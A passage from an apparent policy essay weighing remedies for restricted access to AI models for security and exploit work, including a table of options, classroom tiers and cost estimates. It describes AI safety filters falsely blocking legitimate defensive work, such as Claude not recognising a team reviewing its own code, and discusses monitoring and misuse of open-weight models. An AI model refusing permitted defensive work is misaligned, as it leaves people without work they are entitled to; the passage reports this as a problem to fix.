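Those tests don't measure exploit writing, so they can't show whether a researcher could replace GLM-5.3 with Ergo. Raschka's index of general ability puts Ergo well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which isn't encouraging. Ergo is also hard to run privately, because its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, more than twice Cornelißen's minimum for GLM-5.3.

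A slightly weaker Western model may be good enough for reading logs or reviewing a small company's code, and a bank that bans Chinese software would probably accept the difference. It would also be useful as a second opinion on GLM's reports. But it wouldn't reduce unseen misuse, because criminals can download Ergo as easily as GLM-5.3. Saxe openly accepts this drawback. His remedy should appeal much less to people who consider misuse the main danger than to those who worry most about China.

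### Remedies and the people they would help

The main proposals help different people, and none helps all of them.

| Remedy | Who would gain most | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false blocks | Programmers and defenders whom filters stop by mistake | Exploit work, which filters stop on purpose |
| A student or classroom tier | Students whose school or university applies for them | People who learn alone |
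| Supervised practice environments | Beginners without money or documents | Work on real targets |
| Wide access to closed models, with monitoring | Independent exploit writers | Exploits that users copy before the developer reacts |
| Open-weight models from more countries | Users who don't want to rely on China or on a single provider | Misuse that no developer can see |

Reducing false blocks is the easiest first step because nobody has to apply for anything. Fable 5.2's developer made large cuts in false blocks and still considered its safeguards equally robust. Ng's team might never have switched if Claude had recognised that the team was reviewing its own code.

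Students mostly attack practice programs, so in a classroom tier the developer could restrict the targets instead of investigating the students. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires background checks and company-controlled devices because its members may attack real systems. In a classroom tier, the teacher would register each exercise in advance, and the safeguards would allow exploit work only on a file that matched a registered one. This would be quite safe for a program like CorpoFeed, a contest program that no business uses. An exercise based on React2Shell is riskier because some real servers may still lack the patch, but exploits for that bug are already public.

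Teenagers without a willing teacher would need a practice site that includes the model. The site would have a record of which exercise the learner had opened, so it wouldn't have to rely on a request's wording to tell whether the request was honest. It could also offer a hint before an answer, which would partly address the worry that AI replaces practice. Learners would need the site's permission to take part, but no passport or hardware key.

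Somebody would have to pay for the model use. If each of the 14,286 participants in the 2026 picoCTF contest used a model for 20 exercises, it would cost about $80,000 at AISI's average cost per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, or $1.7 million at AISI's average for GLM-5.2. Contest exercises are mostly easier than AISI's tasks, so the cost should be lower. Still, unless Anthropic or OpenAI donated credits, a university would be tempted to run its practice site on a cheap Chinese model.

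Independent exploit writers would gain nothing from this, because their work involves real software. They need either Saxe's wide access or a more demanding tier that accepts individuals. The second seems a smaller step for Anthropic, which already checks individuals' identities and could ask them for the same evidence of skill it requires from a firm's testers.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects scarce computing power, as well as security fears, to limit who can use the best closed models. He suggests that American allies offer data centres cheap energy in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. If the model supplier broke the contract, its data centre would lose its energy supply. A German testing firm might benefit from such a deal if its government insisted that small companies get a share of the access.

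Leicht and Stimson Center also recommend making systems harder to attack, which would help no matter which models people used. Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but thinks the effort spent on limiting access would do more good if it went into patching and other repairs. The NCSC's finding that good practice would have prevented nearly all the recent attacks supports this. According to Stimson Center, the Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.
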